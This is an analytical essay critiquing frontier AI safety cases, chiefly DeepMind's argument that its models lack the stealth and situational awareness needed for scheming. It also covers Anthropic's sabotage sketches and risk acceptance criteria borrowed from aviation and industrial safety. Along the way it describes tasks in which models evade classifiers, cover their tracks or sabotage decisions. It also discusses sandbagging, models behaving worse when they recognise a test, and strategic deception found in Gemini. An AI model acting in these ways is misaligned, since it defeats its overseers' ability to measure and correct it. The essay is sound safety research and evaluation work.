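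Accidents are still some evidence against the narrower premise. If reviewers at a software company let through a faulty update that nobody designed to fool them, they might also let through a harmful one disguised as a mistake. A saboteur could also choose the most damaging change, whereas an accident is rarely the worst one possible. CrowdStrike's engineers found out about the fault fairly quickly, but the machines had already crashed. DeepMind's comparison with employees doesn't distinguish between oversight that prevents harm and oversight that finds the culprit afterwards.

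A deliberate act would be a better counter-example, and the reviewers mention one in an appendix without describing it. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale disclosed a loss of about €4.9 billion (well over $1 billion) from unauthorised trades that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had concealed. He intended the concealment, if not the loss. The reviewers say that this case, too, involved no covert behaviour at the top human level. DeepMind could dispute that, because Kerviel hid his positions for months from people whose job was to find them. The safety case also lacks a definition of "top human-level stealth", so neither side could settle the point.

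The CrowdStrike incident therefore refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it and weakens the version the argument needs. The Knight Capital incident illustrates how quickly one error can spread, but it does not meet the reviewers' own standard. The objection that DeepMind offered no evidence for its premise is stronger than either example and does not depend on them.

The published review records no reply from DeepMind to these points. The nearest thing to an answer is the company's own list of doubts.

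### Claim C2.2 in the cyber template

The DeepMind case also has gaps between its claims and its evidence. For instance, DeepMind cites its test materials as evidence that the tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming, but doesn't explain why the materials show this. Feakins and colleagues find a similar gap in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They quote claim C2.2 as "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and object that it is supported by evidence when it should be supported by an argument.

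The template bears them out. No argument connects C2.2 to the monitoring programme and the two written procedures meant to support it. Goemans and colleagues explain that they turn to monitoring because nobody can list and test for attacks that don't exist yet, but they don't explain why monitoring would keep the risk acceptable. The missing warrant would have to be something like "The developer will notice any novel attack, and take the model offline, before the attack does unacceptable damage."

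That sentence makes it easier to see what the template's two defeaters challenge. One is that harm could happen faster than the monitors can respond, especially with open-source models, and the other is that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The sentence also shows that the claim, at least as Feakins and colleagues quote it, is too strong, because a plan for responding to novel attacks cannot show that there is no risk of one. At best it could show that the damage would stay within some limit.

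The York objection would be too strict as a general rule about notation, though. Goemans and colleagues attach evidence directly to many of their lowest claims. Feakins and colleagues do the same with the lowest goals in their own case study, and GSN allows it. The external reviewers are stricter and want an argument between every claim and its evidence. C2.2 fails even the more lenient standard that Goemans and colleagues set for themselves, which is that authors must refine a claim until it is specific enough for evidence to support it. C2.2 is a sweeping claim about attacks nobody has seen, just one step below the claim about overall cyber risk.

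Elsewhere the template is candid about what it takes for granted. Goemans and colleagues mark three side-claims as assumptions "unsupported by evidence", each saying that a list is complete:

- Conventional and novel attacks together cover all the cyberattacks that matter.
- The choice of tasks and the choice of pass marks are the only things that determine whether the tests are adequate.
- Poor technique by the evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only important reasons why a test might understate what the model can do.

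Goemans and colleagues regard the first assumption as logically true because "conventional" and "novel" are opposites. They are opposites in everyday English, but the template's glossary defines both words more narrowly. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and "currently observed", while a novel one uses speculative AI capabilities for "currently unknown" methods. An attack that researchers have described in print but nobody has yet carried out fits neither definition. A simple fix is to define a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional. Readers could find this gap only because Goemans and colleagues wrote the assumption down and defined their terms.

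The second assumption looks doubtful given one of the template's own defeaters, which is that adding up scores from separate tasks may miss abilities that matter in combination. How evaluators combine scores is therefore arguably a third factor in whether the tests are adequate. The third assumption is a factual claim that a developer using the template would need to investigate.

### The assumptions in Anthropic's sketches

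Anthropic's sketches set out many of their assumptions before the argument begins, and the main ones are conservative. Grosse assumes that the developer can't rule out that its model is capable of sabotage. If he is wrong and the model is less capable, the developer has taken unnecessary precautions. But if DeepMind's assumption about oversight is wrong, the model is more dangerous than stated in the safety case.

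He also lists precautions that all three sketches assume. The developer reads transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model was really trying. It uses the best prompts and extra training it can devise, and where possible trains the model on the test itself. It runs each test on models of several sizes, because a sudden drop in a larger model's score could mean that the model is hiding its ability. It filters the model's output for anything plainly dangerous. It also avoids training the model against any measurement that the safety case will need, in case the model learns to produce a good reading without being safe. A developer could check whether it had taken each of these precautions, whereas the phrase "default oversight" is too vague to check.

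Some of the assumptions inside the sketches have little support. The first sketch relies on monitoring "features", patterns inside the model that seem to correspond to concepts such as deception. The argument requires that the model hasn't learned to suppress these features, though Grosse says they need not be real components of the model's thinking. His reason for thinking the model hasn't learned this is that the developer never used the features in training, so nothing would have taught the model to hide them. He adds that a model able to hide them unprompted would need capabilities "well beyond what we consider plausible". That may be right, but he offers no evidence for this judgement about a hypothetical future model.

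It was also easier for Grosse to be open because he was not defending the release of a product. An author can list only the assumptions he has thought of. According to the summary of Bowman's talk, Anthropic's later risk analysis of Claude Opus 4, a real deployment, exposed critical constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

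## What capability tests can show

When a model solves a test task, evaluators learn that it has the abilities the task requires. When it fails, they learn less, because it may have failed for a reason that wouldn't apply elsewhere. DeepMind's premise that its model lacks stealth or situational awareness rests on failed tests. The company therefore has to get from "the model failed these tasks" to "the model lacks this ability where we use it". In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers split that step into three parts:

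1. *Proxy validity.* The tasks measure the ability in question, and not some other skill that happens to be needed for them.
2. *Benchmark performance.* The model really did badly on the tasks, by a margin that luck or a convenient pass mark doesn't explain.
3. *Transfer.* A model that does badly on the tasks would also lack the ability in real use, with the tools, memory and information it would have there.

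### DeepMind's tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores

DeepMind used five stealth tasks and eleven situational awareness tasks. Each stealth task gives the model a devious objective to achieve without raising suspicion. In Strategic Rule Breaking, the model answers customer support tickets and can close more of them by ignoring company rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In Cover Your Tracks, it has to remove the traces of its own misconduct. In Classifier Evasion, it has to word forbidden content so that an automated monitor misses it, and in Decision Sabotage, it has to sway a person's decision without getting caught. The fifth stealth task is Oversight Pattern.

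The situational awareness tasks test whether the model can recognise that it is a program running in a particular setting and change that setting to reach its goal. In Max Tokens, for example, the task requires more text than a configuration file allows the model to write at once, so the model can succeed only by finding the limit and editing the file.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tasks and two of the eleven situational awareness tasks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It attempted each situational awareness task 50 times and failed every time on eight of them. Its highest success rate on these tasks was 46%, on Disabled Tool, where it had to give itself access to more tools. On the stealth tasks, it succeeded about 45% of the time on Decision Sabotage and 35% on Oversight Pattern, which DeepMind describes as similar to human performance.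 It did poorly on the other three.

DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that the model performs worse than humans on the stealth tasks. This is true of three tasks but doubtful for the other two. The comparison is also rough because few people took the tests. DeepMind advised readers to take the human scores "with a pinch of salt".

The totals also depend on the pass mark. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once on three situational awareness tasks, but Google DeepMind counts only two as solved. According to the company's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a single success in many attempts is enough in its cybersecurity tests. By that rule, the situational awareness score would be three out of eleven. The stricter pass mark makes sense for measuring reliable ability, but the single-success rule is more cautious when one success could cause harm.

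### How strongly the scores support the claims

The reviewers weighed these results using confirmation theory, under which evidence E supports a claim C if E is more likely when C is true than when C is false. The larger P(E | C) is relative to P(E | not C), the stronger the support.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without stealth would fail Cover Your Tracks 95% of the time and a stealthy model would fail it 20% of the time. Failure would then be almost five times as likely in a model without stealth, making it useful evidence that a model lacks stealth. Now suppose that a stealthy model would fail Strategic Rule Breaking 80% of the time, because the task also needs long-range planning. If a model without stealth would still fail 95% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and failure is only weak evidence. Interpreting a low score therefore requires an estimate of how a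 capable model would have done.

The reviewers published no ratios of their own, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tasks overlap. They used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation. The two reviewers who did this work valued the discipline of it but found the outputs "not directly useful". Their grades were:

| Step | Stealth | Situational awareness |
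|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in use | Weak | Weak |

Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion are the most informative tasks for stealth, since a very stealthy model ought to do well on both and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Decision Sabotage is less informative because it also measures persuasion. The two tasks on which Gemini did about as well as people are among the least specific to stealth, which partly helps DeepMind's claim. But only two of the five tasks give that claim much support.

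The reviewers found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks test whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file, and they estimate that the suite contains about three distinct tests. The suite mostly tests whether a model uses facts about its setting, although DeepMind's definition of situational awareness also covers knowing those facts and seeking out new ones.

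The eleven tasks may amount to more than three distinct tests, though. A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved three of them almost every time but was inconsistent on the others. If nine of the tasks were one test repeated, a model that had mastered some of those nine should have mastered nearly all of them. The nine must at least differ in difficulty, and they may also require different skills.

The reviewers also object that a model could understand its situation and still fail these tasks because it gives up early or uses its tools badly. DeepMind's description of the failures supports this objection, since Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to find a credible strategy and sometimes struggled with planning. DeepMind could answer that a model too poor at planning to pass the tests is probably too poor at planning to sabotage the company. That is a reasonable argument for safety, but it isn't the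 one DeepMind published, and it would no longer hold once the model, or the software around it, got better at planning.

Transfer gets the lowest grade on both sides, largely because prompts, tools and stored memory could supply some of what the bare model lacks. Most of the tests also take place in a single session, so they would miss knowledge that builds up over many sessions. Overall, the reviewers conclude that the results moderately support narrow claims about these tasks and weakly support claims about deployment. That seems fair. The results are still some evidence about deployment, because a model with strong, general abilities of this kind would probably have scored better.

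### How much a clean record proves

Even if the tasks are perfect, a limited number of trials leaves room for rare events. Suppose a model fails dangerously with probability p each time it runs, and each run is independent of the others. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

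After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, so the results are compatible with roughly 3,000 failures in a million uses.

The same formula applies to successes at a dangerous task. On the eight tasks where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all 50 trials, its true success rate could still be almost 6%. If a company met the same kind of problem 10,000 times in a year, the model might succeed nearly 600 times. So 50 failed trials can show that the model cannot solve a task reliably, but not that it never will.

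For systems that run continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials, and the arithmetic is similar. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described this problem in their 1993 paper *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and concluded that testing alone could not establish reliability at that level.

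The reviewers apply the same limit to DeepMind. They write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹, and that no known method can demonstrate this by black-box testing, which examines a system's behavior but not how it works. They give no unit for the figure, which in civil aviation is a rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour.

Aircraft makers reach such levels because they have other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how engineers identify hazards, write safety requirements, and check the software against them with code reviews, automated analysis and tests. They say no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure in this checking. The checks work because engineers understand how the software operates, but they seldom have that understanding of behaviour a system has learned from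 data.

The number of hours is a smaller obstacle for AI than for aircraft, because a developer can copy a model. A million copies running at once would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. All of these calculations also assume that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet, which is a harder problem. DeepMind's situational awareness tasks mostly place the model on a Linux computer with access to configuration files. If the model later works on a different kind of system, or the company updates it, the bound on the failure rate no longer applies, however many trials there were.

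The aviation figure also fits DeepMind's claim poorly, because the claim is about what a model can do, not how often it goes wrong. A model that lacks an ability will not use it even in a billion hours. The statistics matter to DeepMind's argument mainly because tests can miss an ability that rarely works. A model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 50 trials more than a third of the time.

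### Models that underperform or recognise a test

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. This is a defeater for every inability argument that rests on test scores, because a model that hides an ability gets the same result as a model without it. The closer a capable model's probability of failing is to an incapable model's, the weaker the evidence of inability that a failure provides.

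DeepMind itself acknowledges that a model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on these tests. The reviewers complain that it then treats the results as reliable without arguing that sandbagging can be ruled out or offering a technique to reduce the risk. They also call the reasoning circular, because a model needs some situational awareness to underperform strategically, so trusting the situational awareness tests already assumes that the model has little of it.

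The scores have some value despite the circularity. A model that was hiding its situational awareness would have had reason to fail Disabled Tool as well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed that task nearly half the time. Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. In a check of a later model, reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 99.98% of reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. The check tested readability, so it shows that a search for sandbagging is feasible, but not that anyone has done one. Probably no developer can meet the reviewers' demand for "proof" that a model isn't sandbagging, but DeepMind could have offered some evidence.

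Even without deception, evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do. Anthropic (2025) said of its own sabotage tests, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." DeepMind describes giving Gemini 3 Pro software that helped it reason, reflect and plan, which is a weaker check than the task-specific training that a standard inability argument calls for.

A related defeater is test awareness. If a model can tell a test from real work, it may behave differently in each, and the assumption that the two are alike would fail. The results for Gemini are mixed. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, rising to up to 8% when the automated auditor took a red-teaming role. Gemini sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test, and it then usually acted more safely. *Models may behave worse when eval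 aware* describes cases in which Gemini reasoned that its surroundings were artificial and misbehaved more often as a result. It tended to treat these scenarios as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences.

Both studies measured whether Gemini behaves well, so neither shows how often it sandbags, or hides its abilities. The second result might even reassure DeepMind, because a model that interprets a capability test as a puzzle has a reason to try its hardest, and its failures would then be genuine. But evaluators would need to know how the model interpreted each test, and they can't assume that every model will interpret them the same way.

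Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. That reply relies on capability tests, but a tendency to deceive is a reason to trust those tests less. The company might well be right, but it needs evidence that the model did not deliberately underperform on them.

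### How later Gemini models scored

Google DeepMind ran largely the same tests on its later models, most recently Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card (2026) includes the results.

| Model | Results published | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 2 of 11 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4, plus one assumed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
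| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Almost 100% on three tasks that no earlier model solved consistently; no total given | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |

The score fell from two of five to one of four because DeepMind didn't test Deep Think on a stealth task that earlier models had solved, assuming that the new model could solve it too. If that task were counted as solved, the score would still be two of five.

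The totals do not show some changes on individual tasks. Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think matched human performance on Strategic Rule Breaking and approached it on Cover Your Tracks, one of the two tasks the reviewers consider most informative. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the 2.5 models on Oversight Pattern. Anthropic warns in its sketches that an unexpected drop can be a sign of hidden ability. This one could just as easily come from a change in training, and one low score is little evidence either way.

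The change in situational awareness is clearer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three tasks almost every time, including Max Tokens. DeepMind says the model was inconsistent on the others and therefore stayed below the alert threshold. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, nevertheless lists stealth and situational awareness as a "tracked" capability level, separate from the "critical" levels for AI research.

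### Whether inability is still the easiest claim to test

Supporters of inability arguments can reply that the alternatives are harder to test. Showing that a model *cannot* do something requires seeing it fail while it is trying, whereas showing that it *will not* requires predicting its behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. The reviewers accept part of this, and credit DeepMind's claim with avoiding the harder problem of proving the model is aligned.

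The reply holds for models that fail by a wide margin even after serious efforts to help them succeed, and that are too limited to sandbag. Small and older models often meet these conditions. The strongest models meet them for only some abilities, as DeepMind's own results in three areas illustrate.

In cybersecurity, Gemini 2.5 models solved six of twelve hard challenges, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven, so those challenges could no longer support a claim of inability. DeepMind had prepared thirteen harder ones that simulate whole attacks, and in preliminary results Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The inability argument still held because the company had new tests ready, and it will need more when models start to pass these.

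Inability arguments are also becoming harder to make about AI research. In May 2025, Google DeepMind used "an inability argument" to conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unlikely to speed up AI development greatly, because it did poorly compared with experts on research engineering tasks. Its average score was 0.73, where 1 is the score of a good human-written solution. Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. The company says this is still below its alert threshold, and the tasks cover only part of a researcher's job, but its argument no longer rests on the model doing poorly.

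DeepMind had to change the type of argument it used for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level, so a claim of inability would not have been enough to justify the release. DeepMind instead released the model with safeguards and wrote an internal safety case about them. Months later, its analysis concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

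DeepMind's argument about scheming requires only that the model lack either situational awareness or stealth. As situational awareness scores rise, the argument depends more on the model lacking stealth. The published total scores for stealth had barely changed by February 2026, but they come from four or five tasks, only two of which are very informative, and Deep Think was already close to human performance on one of those two.

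## Missing criteria for acceptable risk

Even if DeepMind had perfect tests, a reader could not tell whether the results were good enough without knowing how much risk is tolerable. Safety engineers define tolerable risk with a rule called a risk acceptance criterion. They fix the rule in advance because a developer who chooses a limit after seeing the results can choose one that the system meets. A usable criterion specifies a severity of harm and a limit on the probability of that harm per unit, such as a year of operation or an hour of flight. It also specifies whether the limit applies to one system or to a whole industry.

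### Criteria in established industries

European guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The designer has to show that each such failure has an average probability of less than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and that no single fault can cause one. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones, which might kill a few of the people on board, and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.

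Regulators derived the strictest figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators were prepared to accept that rate for the whole aircraft. Assuming that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

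The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published its figures in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

- For a worker, a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 per year is unacceptable.
- For a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year.
- For both groups, a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 per year is broadly acceptable.
- For society as a whole, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if a single industrial activity is likely to cause one more often than once in 5,000 years.

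Between the upper and lower limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE treats the figures as guidelines.

Safety integrity levels apply to the equipment that controls a hazard. In the international standard IEC 61508, each of the four levels corresponds to a range of failure rates.

| Level | Equipment that acts on demand: chance of failing when needed | Equipment that runs continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
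|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a pressure vessel would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the tolerable rate is one burst in 20,000 years. The relief valve can then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so it has to meet level 3. An engineer can't do this calculation without knowing the tolerable rate.

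### Four top-level claims

| Sketch | Top-level claim | Severity | Tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, March 2024 | The AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths | "Unlikely" |
| Buhl and colleagues, October 2024 | The system does not pose unacceptable risk | An event with at least 1,000 deaths | Below 10⁻⁷ per year |
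| DeepMind, 2025 | The model could not cause severe harm | No threshold | "Could not" |
| Feakins and colleagues, March 2026 | The system does not lead to catastrophic impact | No figure in the claim | No figure in the claim |

Feakins and colleagues quote Clymer and colleagues' definition of catastrophe, which specifies only severity. Two readers could agree that a model is "unlikely" to kill thousands of people while one means a chance of 1 in 10 and the other means 1 in 10 million.

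DeepMind's claim is vague about severity and too strong about probability. Taken literally, "could not" sets the tolerable probability at zero, and no evidence could establish that the probability is zero. The external reviewers noticed that the same paper's abstract uses a softer phrase, "almost certainly incapable", but this describes DeepMind's confidence about the model's abilities and doesn't specify an acceptable risk of harm.

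The York critics' own top-level goal also includes no probability, although they write that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. The external reviewers set a severity threshold for their own work but don't say how often an event that severe would be tolerable.

The threshold for catastrophic harm also varies a lot between documents. New York's RAISE Act, as the external reviewers summarise it, counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or severely injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The reviewers' own threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give examples of catastrophic damage that start at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, well above the 1,000 deaths in their sketch. The CrowdStrike outage, which cost $2 billion or more, would be a catastrophe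 by Clymer and colleagues' definition but falls far below the examples in that footnote. A developer could therefore change its conclusion about a system from "unsafe" to "safe" by citing a different paper.

A high threshold also leaves out smaller harms. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal only becomes a hazardous event once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Aviation handles this well by giving lesser harms their own, looser limits. DeepMind sets no limit for harms below "severe", and the external reviewers object that it doesn't justify leaving them out. Bloomfield and Rushby add that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

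### Testing the one sketch with a number

Buhl and colleagues' figure is only an illustration, but it is still worth testing, since the other three sketches give nothing to test.

Buhl and colleagues' limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths, once in 10 million years, is strict by HSE's standard. HSE's limit for an accident with 50 deaths is once in 5,000 years. If that limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, which is a common way to extend it, an accident with 1,000 deaths should happen at most once in 100,000 years. Buhl and colleagues' limit is a hundred times stricter, but it applies to a single AI system, so a hundred systems that each had the maximum allowed risk would together reach HSE's limit.

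A bigger weakness is that the limit is the same for every event that kills 1,000 people or more. A system with a 1 in 20 million chance per year of killing all eight billion people would pass, with an expected 400 deaths per year, while a system with a 1 in 5 million chance per year of killing exactly 1,000 people would fail, with an expected one death every 5,000 years. A developer mainly worried about extinction would need further limits for larger events.

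Feakins and colleagues also write that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and multiplying it by any probability gives an infinite risk. They turn to the principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. But the problem only arises if one multiplies the two quantities and counts extinction as infinitely bad. Aviation regulators set a maximum probability for each band of severity, and a regulator could add a band for extinction without deciding exactly how bad it is, though choosing that maximum would still be hard.

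### The demand for a stated limit

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that the tolerability and nature of AI risks "are not sufficiently elaborated". They were discussing companies' safety frameworks (the policies that apply to all of a developer's models) and international commitments made in Seoul that year, but the criticism applies equally to most of the sketches. Bloomfield and Rushby want analysts to ask which risks are tolerable, to whom and under what circumstances, and who bears the risks and gets the benefits.

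Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, make a sharper demand. They write in a series of personal essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its view that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and concluded that none states how much residual risk the company considers acceptable. They ask each company to publish:

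- the total risk it expects to create;
- how reliable its safeguards are;
- how often it would accept a test missing a dangerous ability;
- the highest risk, after all safeguards, at which it would still go ahead;
- how it arrived at each number.

Collman and colleagues' finding is slightly overstated. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the company to release models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to keep developing those it rated "high". They call this an example of a company stating the risk it will accept, though it is stated in words and they consider the level far too high. They also point out that Anthropic's safety case sketches describe the ideal safety case as a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

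Collman and colleagues argue that even if any such number would be a guess, a guess within a factor of ten is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster has very different practical implications from a 0.2% chance. They expect people to dispute the numbers and consider that the reason to publish them.

This reply is strongest for the fourth item on their list. A company can decide the highest risk it would accept even if it has no good way to estimate the total risk. For example, a board could decide not to release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a thousand people. People outside the company could then argue about that figure without knowing anything about machine learning. People who don't share Collman and colleagues' pessimism could also want such a limit, since a company that thinks the danger is tiny should find it easy to name a strict one. But until someone can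 estimate the risk, a company could publish an impressive limit and simply assert that it meets it.

### How critical is DeepMind's system?

An acceptance criterion also tells reviewers how strong the evidence has to be. The external reviewers found that DeepMind's case has no quantitative risk target and doesn't classify how critical the system is. They argue that without these, nobody can determine what evidence would be good enough. They made their own assessment using three factors from ISO 26262, a safety standard that car makers use.

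The reviewers rated the possible outcomes, such as an attack on national infrastructure or help with a biological weapon, at the highest level of any recognised severity scale.

If "internal deployment" covers all of Google, the model might work on systems that serve billions of people. The reviewers think exposure is substantial even if only Google DeepMind uses the model.

*Controllability* is how well people could limit the harm once it had begun. A scheming model would act covertly, and the people overseeing it might tire of alerts or trust the machine too much. The reviewers conclude that nobody can assume controllability is high.

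Together, these ratings point to high criticality. The reviewers say similar ratings in cars or aircraft would trigger the strictest requirements, including formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment.

The reviewers were right to rate controllability without relying on DeepMind's conclusion that the model is too poor at stealth to hide. DeepMind could object that the rating assumes what is in dispute, because that conclusion is its whole argument. But engineers classify a system before they give it credit for passing tests, since the classification determines how demanding the tests should be.

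The reviewers apply the car scale loosely. In ISO 26262, exposure means how often a vehicle is in a situation where a fault could hurt someone, not how many people a company serves. The reviewers count Google's size under exposure, although it already makes the possible outcomes more severe. The top severity class for cars also begins with injuries that could kill one person, so one death and a million deaths get the same rating. It is still reasonable to rate criticality as high, because an AI agent that writes code all day has many opportunities to do damage. That rating supports the demand for stricter evidence, but it doesn't set the missing limit on acceptable risk.

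### Can capability thresholds do the job?

Most developers already set thresholds for dangerous abilities rather than for risk. They test whether a model has reached these thresholds and add safeguards if it has. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use such thresholds as proxies for risk and later ones to measure risk more directly. Ability thresholds have an advantage because a developer can test for them now, whereas it can't observe a probability of one in ten million.

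Established industries also use substitutes. Aviation's rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe doesn't specify a probability, and an engineer can check it by examining the design. But aviation applies this rule in addition to its numerical limit.

A capability threshold can substitute for a criterion for acceptable risk only if there is reason to think that any model below the threshold poses an acceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues say explicitly that a safety case has to justify the developer's thresholds as well as show that the model is below them. Justifying a threshold requires some idea of what risk is acceptable. DeepMind's framework of February 2025, as Collman and colleagues quote it, defines its critical levels as those at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" without safeguards. This definition already relies on a notion of severe harm, so the thresholds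 can't be used to define it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds the same problem in a developer's framework that treats each capability threshold as an implicit risk tolerance. It gives that framework a score of 10% for defining its risk tolerance even in words.

Risk also depends on things that a capability test doesn't measure, such as the number of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in a million would try to carry out an attack each year, and that a model's help raises each attacker's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. With a million users, the expected number of extra successful attacks is 0.0001 per year. With 100 million users it is 0.01, although the model and its test scores are the same. A threshold that is adequate for a release to a million users might therefore be far too lax for a release to 100 million.

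Feakins and colleagues suggest that safety integrity levels may be analogous to the levels in company frameworks, and would like industry standards to support the company levels. So far the resemblance is fairly superficial. An integrity level specifies how reliably a safeguard has to work, which engineers derive from a tolerable rate of accidents, whereas an AI capability level describes how dangerous the model could be without safeguards. Capability levels would be more like integrity levels if each one set a maximum failure rate for the safeguards it triggers.

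### Who should set the limit

There are good reasons for DeepMind's position that society should judge which harms are severe. HSE's approach grew out of a public inquiry into nuclear safety, and Bloomfield and Rushby, who are among the critics, also call tolerability a social and political question. They point out that people tolerate deaths from cars more readily than deaths from aircraft or trains, and that the tolerable risk from self-driving cars has been put a hundred times lower than from human drivers. An AI company has no special insight into these preferences. It also profits from a lax limit, while most of the people a catastrophe would kill never agreed to the risk. HSE sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers out of a similar concern.

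But DeepMind's position only explains why the company shouldn't make the final decision. An aircraft maker doesn't choose the limit of 10⁻⁹, yet it has to say which limit it claims to meet. Where no regulator has set a limit, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the developer can choose one and reviewers should assess the choice. DeepMind could have adopted a provisional figure, such as the $1 billion in the RAISE Act, and invited others to correct it. A company that deploys a model has accepted whatever risk comes with it, so leaving the question open doesn't give society the decision.

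### Numerical criteria by late 2026

As of October 2026, no developer, regulator or standards body appears to have published a limit on the probability of catastrophic harm from a frontier model. There is less evidence for the last few months before that date, and a company could have an undisclosed limit.

Several developers have set numerical thresholds for things other than acceptable risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework, like the RAISE Act, sets one for severity, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. xAI's framework of August 2025 comes closest in form to a criterion for acceptable risk. It includes numerical "risk acceptance criteria", such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and lying in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. These are pass marks for tests, and xAI would still have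 to show what level of risk a model that just meets them would pose.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to set acceptance criteria for each major risk. These criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do and may include estimates of risk, but the code lets companies choose the numbers. Standards bodies are further behind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that existing standards for managing AI risk mainly address narrow systems built for particular tasks. An engineer who specifies a relief valve can look up the failure rates for each integrity level, but developers writing frontier AI safety cases still have no comparable table.

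## Missing estimates of probability and confidence

Most of the published sketches give no numerical estimate of how safe the system is or how confident the assessors can be of that. Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to deliver both judgements. A limit such as one catastrophe in ten million years is only useful if someone estimates whether the system meets it, and a decision-maker needs to know how far to trust that estimate because it may be wrong.

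### Safety and confidence

An aircraft engineer might claim that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁹ per hour and have 95% confidence in that claim, which means that the engineer expects to be wrong about one such assessment in twenty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster who says it will be sunny tomorrow has been right 19 times out of 20, that record is a reason to be 95% confident in the claim.

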